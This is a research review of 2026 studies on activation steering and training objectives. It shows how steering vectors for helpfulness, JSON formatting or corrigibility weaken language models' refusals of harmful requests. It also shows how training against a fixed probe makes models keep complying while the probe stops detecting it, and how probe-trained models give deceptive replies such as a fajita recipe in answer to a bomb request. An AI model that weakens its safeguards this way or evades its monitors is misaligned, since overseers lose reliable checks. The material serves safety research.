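The traits' names were a poor guide to whether turning them up would raise or lower harmful compliance. Turning up sycophancy or openness generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But turning up willingness to coordinate with other AI systems lowered it, and so did turning up opposition to LGBTQ rights. Turning up that opposition also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so they appeared safer at least partly because they refused more requests of all kinds. Steering the opposite way roughly reversed these effects.

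The audit's MMLU scores mostly changed little. Gemma's scores could hardly have served as a warning, because the unsteered model scored 22%, which is worse than guessing.

### Vectors for helpfulness and formatting

A month earlier, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, took the position of a developer who only wants a more useful product. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a helpful and a refusing reply, and a formatting vector from 400 queries with and without a request for JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the formatting vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

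The researchers then gave three steered models 400 harmful requests in plain wording. Both vectors raised harmful compliance in all three. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B.

The way the compliance vector was built helps explain its result, since it is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Although its training examples were all harmless, nothing in them limited its effect to refusals of harmless requests. JSON is a better example of an unrelated concept, but the size of its effect is less certain. On another set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model, when scored by one automatic judge, and by 3 to 5 points when scored by another. The two judges' scores also differed for Llama 3 without steering, with refusal rates of 25% and 86%.

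Xiong and colleagues suggest that formatting affects refusals by changing how the reply starts. Both vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where the model normally begins either a refusal or an answer, and later text tends to continue whichever one it began.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The audit's explanation is that any steering vector pointing partly against the refusal direction lowers activity along it, whatever concept the vector is meant to represent. The refusal direction is the difference vector between harmful and harmless requests, and less activity along it makes refusal less likely.

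A constructed two-dimensional example shows how the scaling factor affects refusals. Suppose the horizontal axis is the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever activity along it is above 5. The steering vector has length 1 and a cosine of −0.3 to that axis, so its coordinates are about (−0.3, 0.95) and it points almost entirely along the other axis. Adding it with scaling factor s changes refusal activity by −0.3 × s, a fall of 3 when s is 10 and of 12 when s is 40.

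| Request | Unsteered | Size 10 | Size 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain wording | 10 (refuses) | 7 (refuses) | −2 (answers) |
| Harmful, adversarial wording | 7 (refuses) | 4 (answers) | −5 (answers) |
| Harmless but alarming | 6 (refuses) | 3 (answers) | −6 (answers) |

With a push of size 10, a developer who tested only plain requests would see no loss of safety and one fewer false refusal. But the model would now answer the harmful request whose wording had already brought refusal activity closer to the threshold. If the cosine were +0.3 instead, the same push would raise refusal activity on an ordinary question from 3 to 6, and the model would refuse it.

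Real refusals have no sharp threshold, but they can still weaken suddenly as a concept is amplified. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) amplified corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B. Corrigibility is roughly a willingness to accept correction, and many safety researchers would want a model to have more of it. On plain requests, harmful compliance rose by 0.7 points at a factor of 0.5, by 16.1 at 1.0 and by 43.7 at 1.5, so tripling the factor increased the side effect about sixtyfold.

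The March audit tested the geometric explanation by comparing each vector's cosine to the refusal direction with its effect on harmful compliance. With one kind of adversarial wording, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2% with that wording, but 66% on plain requests and 88% with the other adversarial wording. Each of these percentages is based on only nine vectors.

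The researchers also report that the relationship is steeper in larger models, and conclude that these models' safeguards are more sensitive to steering. The difference may be partly an artefact of how steering strength was measured, because they applied the same factors to every model without rescaling the vectors to a common length. Li and Kasneci used a smaller factor when training on Qwen 14B because activations at its steered layer are larger.

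### What the overlap leaves unexplained

In the two-dimensional example, removing the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction turns (−0.3, 0.95) into (0, 0.95), and refusal activity no longer changes at any steering strength. In the six models, the same correction typically shrank the change in harmful compliance by only 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore causes only part of the effect, and the high correlations must also have another source. For instance, vectors that oppose the refusal direction may share other components that weaken refusals.

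Experiments with random vectors support the same conclusion. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that steering in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 to any fixed direction. A random vector of size 40 would therefore move refusal activity by about 0.6, far too little to matter in the example above, so some of the loss of refusals must come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

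Reversing a vector that weakens refusals mostly strengthened them in the Qwen models, as expected. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Li and Kasneci found that with some kinds of adversarial wording, harmful compliance rose whether they turned the traits up or down.

Correcting for a single direction fails, probably for two reasons. Other researchers have found several independent directions that control refusal, so a vector can be perpendicular to the standard refusal direction and still oppose another. Later layers also transform their inputs, so a change that looks harmless at one layer may work against refusal at a later one.

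### Repairing the vector

The easiest fix is to change the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. Llama 3 8B complied with 5% of plain harmful requests with the new vector, compared with 36% with the old one and 4% without steering. It still refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than it did without steering. This was a preliminary test on one model.

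Li and Kasneci's reply to the audit, which appeared in August 2026, is more general. Li had worked on the audit, and Kasneci had too. They argue that the part of a steering vector that weakens refusals is largely separate from the part that does the useful work, so a developer can remove it. They do not assume that this part is the refusal direction. Instead, they let an optimiser search for the direction to remove, and then restore the vector to its original length. The model's own weights do not change. The search minimises

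L_safety + λₑ (L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

L_safety is high if steering makes words typical of refusals less likely in replies to harmful requests. L_effect measures how far the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts about the chosen trait, and L_false measures any added tendency to refuse harmless requests. The limits εₑ and ε_f are the highest values of L_effect and L_false that the developer will accept. Each coefficient, λₑ or λ_f, rises while its limit is exceeded and falls once the limit is met, so nobody has to tune the coefficients for every vector.

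The researchers repaired vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The table shows harmful compliance at a factor of 1, averaged over the three traits and over both plain requests and six kinds of adversarial attack.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
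| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen 14B but only about 15% in the other two models. The learned repair undid nearly all of it in Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered level. It can go below that level because the objective keeps rewarding further refusals as long as the two limits hold. The repair also worked against the three of the six attacks that were not used in the search.

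The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect. They changed the intended trait 105% as much as the original vectors did in Qwen 7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen 14B, where the figure dropped to about 75% when the trait was turned up. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests, but on harmless questions that sound dangerous they rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vectors. This rise was mostly in Llama, where the original vectors had reduced false refusals.

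The repair is less reliable at high factors. Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three traits, harmful compliance stayed within 5 points of the unsteered level in every combination of model, factor and attack. But for corrigibility alone, in Llama at a factor of 1.5, it was 7.1 points above the unsteered level on plain requests and 12.5 points above it under one attack. The original vector had raised harmful compliance by 43.7 and 47.2 points respectively, so the repair removed most of the increase. However, the search used a factor of only 0.5 for this model, and a developer who goes well beyond that factor cannot count on the same protection.

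The useful and harmful parts of a steering vector lie close enough together that a careless search can remove both. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits from the search for one vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended trait weakened. The directions to remove also differ between traits, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84. Removing the average of the three directions they had found from a sycophancy vector in Qwen 7B cut the increase in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas a search made for that vector brought harmful compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Each new vector therefore needs its own search, which takes one and a half to two hours on a single high-end processor.

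The method also worked on a vector for conciseness, a concept seemingly unrelated to safety. In Qwen 7B, the original vector raised average harmful compliance by 8 points, while the repaired one lowered it by 12.3 points and kept the answers just as short. But other side effects remain. The original vectors lowered Llama's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by about 6 points, and the repaired ones lowered it slightly more.

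### Safety tests that disagree

Developers can repair only the damage their tests reveal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé steered models to make fewer false refusals. Every method they tried achieved this without harming general abilities or refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, but made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2026) covers bias, hallucination and other safety-related behaviours. It found substantial entanglement between them with every steering method, meaning that steering one behaviour also changed others. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to attack the steered model themselves before release, and again whenever the steering vector, layer or strength changes.

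Even tests that all concern harmful requests can give conflicting results. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited a technique that adds a trait's vector while a model trains on data that would teach it the trait. The vector supplies the trait during training, which puts less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Earlier support for the technique relied on MMLU scores, which had barely changed, and this audit also found little change in them.

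With a hallucination vector, raising the factor from 0 to 3 cut harmful compliance by 39 to 85 percentage points on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In Qwen 14B, harmful compliance fell from 91% to 6%, while hallucination fell only to 70% on the researchers' scale. Much of the drop in compliance may come from repairing damage done by the training data, because models trained on the hallucination data without steering complied far more often than those trained on sycophancy data.

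A sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the benchmark. In Qwen 14B, harmful compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on a second benchmark and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but a developer who used only one benchmark could have concluded that the vector was harmless, helpful or dangerous, depending on the benchmark.

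## Training experiments: making a concept count for more through the objective

To make a lasting change, a developer can train the model to favour responses that express a concept, instead of steering it each time it runs. The usual training objective rewards good responses and penalises departures from the original model, so the developer only needs to add a score for the concept to the reward.

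### The objective and its best solution

Much of a chat model's behaviour comes from post-training, the stage after it has learned to predict text. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, and a reward r(x, y) rates that response. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the responses π generates. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

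At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can no longer improve the total. This is only possible if r − β · ln(π/π₀) has the same value for every response to a given prompt, which gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The symbol ∝ means that the results must then be rescaled to add up to 1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain how a developer can control what a model learns.

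If the developer adds a concept score s(x, y) with weight λ, the reward becomes r + λs and the best solution becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r / β) · exp((λ/β) · s)

The last factor has the same form as exp(αM) in the steering formula, with λ/β in place of the scaling factor α. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, and it holds only at the ideal optimum. Real training uses a limited number of steps and examples, and may end far from that optimum. The training formula also covers whole responses rather than the single next token in the steering formula.

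The table shows what the formula implies at λ = 1 for two responses that differ only in their concept scores, by one point.

| β | λ/β | Odds of the higher-scoring response multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |

Lowering β has the same effect on the concept as raising λ, so capping λ does not limit the concept's influence.

The two coefficients still have different effects, because β also divides the main reward. Suppose a correct but plain answer has a reward of 2 and a playfulness score of 1, while a playful but wrong answer has a reward of 1 and a playfulness score of 3. The original model gives both the same probability. Their totals are 2 + λ and 1 + 3λ, so training favours the correct answer when λ is below 0.5 and the wrong answer when λ is above 0.5. β determines only how strong the preference is. At β = 0.5, the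 correct answer is 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one when λ is 0, and the wrong answer is 7.4 times as likely as the correct one when λ is 1.

### What preference data already teaches

The main reward may already favour concepts that nobody meant to reward. It often comes from preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. If the chosen responses tend to be more flattering or contain more bold text, DPO rewards those features too.

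Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to look for such lessons in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring which response was the chosen one. For each group and each cluster they then computed

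Δ = average of u inside the group − average of u in the other pairs

For a single pair, u is the share of the cluster's features that are active only in the chosen response, minus the share active only in the rejected one. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes general differences, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

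The audit's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each cluster's activity changed between answers Llama-3.1-8B wrote before and after DPO. A second version, which looked for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. It had less data to base its predictions on, since many of its prompt clusters covered only about 0.1% of the dataset.

Some of the preference pairs taught the model harmful behaviour. In some, the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the model became less resistant to such requests after DPO. Others taught it to flatter users who proposed physics theories, to name the benchmark a question came from, and to add web links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

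### Four ways to change the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

| Method | What the developer does during training |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | subtracts λs from the reward |
| Activation steering | steers the model towards the concept |
| Inoculation prompting | adds an instruction that asks for the concept |
| Data filtering | removes examples or words that express the concept |

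The developer can make the model learn more of a concept by adding λs to the reward or by steering against the concept during training. Filtering can't be reversed in this way, because it can only remove what the model would otherwise learn.

Steering and prompting seem to work backwards, and the loss that Bhalla and colleagues derive for DPO shows why:

loss = −ln σ(βD + λA)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. D measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and A measures how much the steering or the instruction has already raised it. The pressure on the weights to increase D is proportional to σ(−(βD + λA)). At the start of training D is 0, so this value is 0.50 without any intervention. It falls to 0.12 if steering towards the concept makes λA equal to 2, and rises to 0.88 if steering against the concept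 makes λA equal to −2. The weights have less to learn when the steering or the instruction already accounts for the preference, which Bhalla and colleagues call "explaining away" the concept.

A developer who steers a model towards honesty during training, hoping to make it more honest, could therefore end up with a less honest model once the steering stops.

### Planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B

To test the four methods on a known target, the researchers planted five traits in separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. In the first stage of post-training, the model imitated example responses, about 5% of which the researchers had rewritten to show the trait. In the second stage, DPO, they replaced about 5% of the pairs with new ones in which only the chosen response showed the trait. The goblin version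 then mentioned goblins in half of its sampled answers to OLMES, a collection of ability tests.

Bhalla and colleagues had to introduce the traits in the first stage as well, because DPO has difficulty teaching a behaviour that the model almost never shows. The formula for the best solution can only multiply a response's existing probability. If one response in a million shows the trait, multiplying its odds by 7 gives seven in a million, while multiplying them by 22,000 gives about 2%. They report that a lower β with faster learning could replace the first stage, but would reduce the model's abilities.

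All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits when applied during DPO. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for traits such as formality, which affect a whole response.

The experiment also showed that a difference vector can detect a trait well but steer the model poorly. The vectors identified texts with each trait almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the same vectors were used to steer the model at run time, the best score was 1.58 out of 2 for overconfidence but only 0.20 for conflict avoidance.

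Planted traits are easy to target because their examples differ from the alternatives in one clear respect. The lessons already present in Dolci were harder to separate. Attempts to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced tables, emojis and dashes too. Scores based on autoencoder features had smaller off-target effects than other scores, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Of the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

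Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to their assumption that the concepts are independent. A classifier for bold text may measure heavy formatting in general, and the training term would then act on all of it. The researchers counted the formatting by searching for the symbols directly, so a lenient judge can't explain the spillover.

### Amplifying refusals and playfulness

In the trials most relevant to up-weighting, the researchers tried to strengthen the safeguards that DPO had weakened. They wanted four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Reward shaping was the only method that achieved this fairly consistently. A larger weight on the refusal score made the models refuse more often, and the models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

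The researchers first applied steering to the chosen responses, to make training compensate by strengthening refusals. Unexpectedly, the refusal vector became less effective in the resulting models, and applying it at the same strength at run time produced fewer refusals than before. Recomputing the vector from the trained model reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. The researchers suspect that the models learned to bypass the steering.

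A second version worked better. Where Dolci teaches compliance, the rejected response is sometimes a refusal, so DPO penalises refusing. The researchers steered the model towards refusal while it processed these rejected responses. They intended the steering, rather than the model's own tendency to refuse, to account for what training penalised. Reward shaping avoids the difficulty because it doesn't specify a change at a particular layer.

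The personality experiment rewarded playfulness in every training example. Playfulness increased steadily with λ, while accuracy on OLMES fell roughly linearly. The theory of steering predicts a range of small factors with almost no loss, where the loss grows with the square of the factor, but this experiment showed no such range. The two losses are not directly comparable, since the theory concerns predictive accuracy on ordinary text, while OLMES measures correct answers.

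Raising λ worked less well for sycophancy in general, reducing it only to about its level before DPO. Very large values of λ lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy any further. The researchers had found few clearly sycophantic examples outside the physics questions, and they suggest that a training term has little effect on a concept that rarely appears clearly in the preference data. A developer who responds to a weak result by raising λ may therefore lose accuracy without further changing the trait.

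### Why a push during training works in reverse

Preventative steering adds a trait's vector only during training. It comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples without preference pairs. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are difference vectors for character traits. The answers used to build a persona vector come from a language model that responds to questions with instructions to show the trait or its opposite. A second model discards answers that do not fit.

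A constructed example shows why the trait ends up weaker. Suppose the model's activity along the trait's direction starts at 2, and the training examples are easiest to predict when it is 10. If training closes the gap completely, the weights have to contribute 8 minus whatever the push adds.

| Push during training | Activity at the start | Change learned by the weights | Activity after the push ends |
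|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +8 | 10 |
| 6 towards the trait | 8 | +2 | 4 |
| 12 towards the trait | 14 | −4 | −2 |
| 6 against the trait | −4 | +14 | 16 |

Grant and colleagues measured something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice. A judge scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Without steering, training raised the model's activity along the persona vector by 5.7 units. When they added the vector at a strength of 2, training lowered the model's own activity along it by 7.0 units.

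The protection grew with the strength of the push.

| Steering strength during training | "Evil" score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the direction of the push matters.

To check that the training signal causes the effect, the researchers altered the signal without any steering. When they forced its component along the vector to point away from the trait at every layer, one pass through the malicious data gave a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to point towards the trait, training on normal data gave a score of 97.7. This shows that a persistent push on the weights can create a trait that the data does not contain. But the intervention was extreme and damaged coherence, and a regularisation term with a modest weight would not fix the signal's direction.

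Removing the component altogether barely helped, with a score of 89.6. The model could evidently learn the trait without it, so activity along a single direction is only part of the explanation.

There is less evidence that steering against a concept makes a model learn more of it. The loss formula predicts this effect, and the forced training signal also supports it, but the weakened refusal vector shows that steering during training can also have unintended effects.

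### What preventative steering costs

Grant and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also stops a model from learning harmless traits. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that a selective method would block the malice but let the model learn the capitals. Without steering, the model wrote 99% of its text in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, it wrote only 51% in capitals, and its "evil" score was still 37.5. Strengths of 3 or more blocked the malice almost completely, but also blocked the capitals.

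The method also failed for some traits. It lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, and only from 99.2 to 98.5 in the smaller Qwen3-4B at a strength of 3. In Qwen3-4B, the training signal pointed away from hallucination even before steering, so a simple measurement beforehand could have predicted the failure there, though not in Qwen2.5-7B.

The traits also affected each other unequally. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on sycophantic data. The sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered the "evil" score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The vectors had similar lengths, so the size of the push does not explain the difference.

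In the audit by Tang and colleagues, the side effect appeared at much lower factors than the intended one. Most of the change in refusals occurred at factors up to 1.25, where the models trained with the hallucination vector still scored above 96% for hallucination. The side effect did not always grow with the factor. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance fell from 61% to 14.5% at a factor of 2.25, then rose again to 22% at 3.

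Preventative steering did keep the text coherent at every factor in that audit, whereas steering against hallucination at run time reduced Llama's coherence to 40% at a factor of 3. The comparison favours preventative steering only on coherence. For the run-time tests, Tang and colleagues steered the original models, which already showed little of either trait, so the results cannot show which method removes an established trait with fewer side effects.

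### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes an unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it, so the model has to learn the task from other information. This up-weights the remaining concepts.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, cite a 2025 study that used ablation to suppress unintended generalisations such as gender bias, and apply a version of it to hospital records. Their models predict from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days. A model can do well on this task by exploiting a hospital's templates and separators, which may correlate with deaths there but have nothing to do with the patient's condition. Another language model labelled each autoencoder feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact. During fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the stream h at one layer with

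h − Σ fⱼ dⱼ

where the sum runs over the artefact features, fⱼ is a feature's activation and dⱼ its direction. They trained only the layers above that point. The subtraction leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged, so clinical information that the autoencoder missed still gets through.

The dataset had 49,832 notes and only about 1,830 deaths. Mu and Chen report that the method gave better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. In one case, it corrected a false alarm while keeping the clinical evidence.

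The method removes every feature labelled as an artefact, however weakly active, so a wrong label can delete useful evidence from every note. It may also miss artefacts that the autoencoder represents poorly. The "evil" experiment is another reason for caution, because Grant and colleagues blocked the training signal along one direction and the model still learned the trait. But they left the activity in place, so their result doesn't directly refute ablation. Mu and Chen's models also produce a single risk estimate, so the success of ablation there may not carry over to models that write free text.

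### A penalty that moved style in both directions

Regularisation can have mixed effects even when its term is simple. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, tried to correct the overused words and formatting typical of language models by rewarding less certain predictions. The training loss was

cross-entropy − λH

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It measures variety in general and does not target any particular stylistic habit.

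Mahapatra trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch, one for each value of λ. He then divided the frequency of each stylistic feature in each model's output by its frequency in the training text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

| Stylistic feature | Ratio at λ = 0 | Ratio at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "landscape" | 18.97 | 3.43 |
| Numbered lists | 1.72 | 3.21 |
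| "However" at the start of a sentence | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| "Essentially" | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The penalty made "landscape" much less overused and brought "however" and hedging closer to normal. But it nearly doubled the use of numbered lists, which were already too common, and made "essentially" even rarer.

The average ratio hid these opposite movements. It rose from 0.63 at λ = 0 to 0.96 at 0.1 and 2.16 at 1, then fell to 0.78 at 5. Each value of λ had only one model, so part of this pattern may be chance variation between training runs.

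Mahapatra considers λ = 5 the best setting because it produced the most varied text with an average ratio fairly close to 1. But the model's perplexity rose from 48 to 787, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely options. Mahapatra interprets the rise as greater diversity without a loss of quality, but random words would also be diverse and hard to predict. The setting λ = 0.1 seems better, since its average ratio was closer to 1 and its perplexity rose only to 54. Neither result shows what the same penalty would do in a large model or during later fine-tuning.

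### How the risks differ from those of run-time steering

A developer can change a steering factor between two requests, but has to train again to try another λ. Going back to an earlier copy of the model removes a bad change, but also discards everything else the model has learned since. Some developers store a change as a separate set of weights that they can remove or scale down, though doing so affects everything in the set at once. Further training can sometimes repair the damage, as it did for the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, if someone has noticed the problem.

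Training can also change behaviour that the objective doesn't target. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used 240 questions in eight categories of misalignment to test models trained to write insecure code. The models learned the coding task first and became misaligned on unrelated questions only with further training, so stopping early could keep the skill without the misalignment. The length of training therefore affects how far a change spreads, as do λ and β.

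A regularisation term meant to contain such spread can block useful learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes testing each term on general questions after harmful fine-tuning, on the narrow task that the fine-tuning taught, and on harmless datasets. A developer who up-weights a concept through training would need the same range of tests.

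Training also affects the tools a developer might use afterwards. If a refusal vector works less well after training, a steering factor chosen on the original model no longer has the effect it had in testing. A related risk is that training on a score computed from the model's activations may change those activations without changing the behaviour.

Run-time steering can have lasting effects if another model is trained on the steered model's outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector. This happened for every trait tested, and even for random vectors. The students learned the shift because they trained without the steering vector, whereas preventative steering adds the vector during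 training so that the model doesn't need to learn the shift. A company that trains its next model on a steered model's answers could therefore make the change permanent without intending to.

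## Training on a probe: whether the measure survives being optimised

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. A developer who wants a more honest model can train it to lower the probe's dishonesty score, but the probe may then be unreliable for checking the finished model. Training rewards any change that lowers the score. The model may become more honest, or it may keep lying while its activations change so that the probe gives them a low score. In the second case, the developer would have failed to change the behaviour and could no longer use the probe to detect it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

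A linear probe computes z = w · h + b from an activation h and flags the text if z is above 0. Suppose harmful answers average 2 and harmless ones −2. If training shifts every activation so that z falls by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The probe now flags almost nothing, though the answers may not have changed. But the two groups are still 4 apart, and a new probe with its threshold at −4 would separate them as well as the old one did. Training can therefore make one probe fail without removing the information that other probes could use.

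### Fixed and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested for both kinds of failure. The researchers studied harmfulness in two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse. They studied honesty in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

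They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probes scored the activations on every token. Training then minimised

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of Σ max(0, 1 + zₖ)

where zₖ is the score from probe k and the sum runs over the probes. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, a token at 0 costs 1, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing. The second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary instructions, with β set to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. Nothing else in the objective told the model what a good answer looks like.

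The researchers compared three ways of treating the probes: keeping them fixed, refitting them from their current weights after every step, and training new ones from scratch after every step. Refitting used the same labelled texts each time, but with the changed model's activations on them. The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "set of 16" consists of non-linear probes and flags a token if any of them does.

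| Probes in the objective | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Set of 16, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Set of 16, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Set of 16, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models went on complying. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary, as in the example above. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell to about the level of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct (0.09) or fairly close to it. The exact values are uncertain, because Llama trained with the refitted linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in a second evaluation of the same saved models. The gap between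 fixed and refitted probes is too large for noise of that size to explain.

During training, the refitted linear probe turned by up to about 90° from its starting direction. Probes can differ almost this much without any change in the model. In another model, which stayed the same throughout, ten toxicity probes trained on different samples had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.25, an angle of about 76°. The rotation alone therefore doesn't show that the model completely reorganised its representation of harm.

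On Mistral, training on refitted probes reduced harmfulness with less loss of ability than DPO when both used the same 500 to 1,000 pairs of answers. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were about equal. Both did better than adding a difference vector at run time.

The researchers tested honesty with 100 prompts that press the model to contradict a belief it states when asked plainly. The unmodified Qwen3-14B stayed consistent with its stated belief 47% of the time. This rose to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with the set of 16 and 75% with a set of linear probes, and general ability held up. The researchers chose each saved version by its score on these same 100 prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. The harmfulness results do not have this problem, because the researchers did not use the 40 requests to choose the saved versions.

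### Fajitas in place of a refusal

The selected models with refitted probes had low harmfulness scores, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A request for a message harassing a gay colleague produced a warm note of support. When asked for a script to hijack computers, the model wrote one that looked right but did not work. One request for a plan to post fake reviews produced a numbered list with no entries.

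Other replies were safe only in that they contained no usable instructions. The model answered a request for a guide to manipulating someone into suicide with "What a wonderful topic!" and then gave conventional advice on supporting a person in distress. A large share of the replies, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text.

This happens because the objective penalises activations that resemble those of harmful text but has no term for a clear, honest refusal, so a recipe, a fake program and a string of numbers all satisfy it. The ability tests did not detect the damage because they contain no harmful requests. The honesty training did not have this side effect. Asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen invented whistleblowers, while the trained versions stayed on the subject and disputed the premise.

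The new behaviour was also easy to undo. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model with the refitted set of 16 probes went from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12 after the same training. By contrast, trying to remove the refusal direction barely affected the models with refitted probes, presumably because they had hardly been refusing before.

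### What new probes could still read

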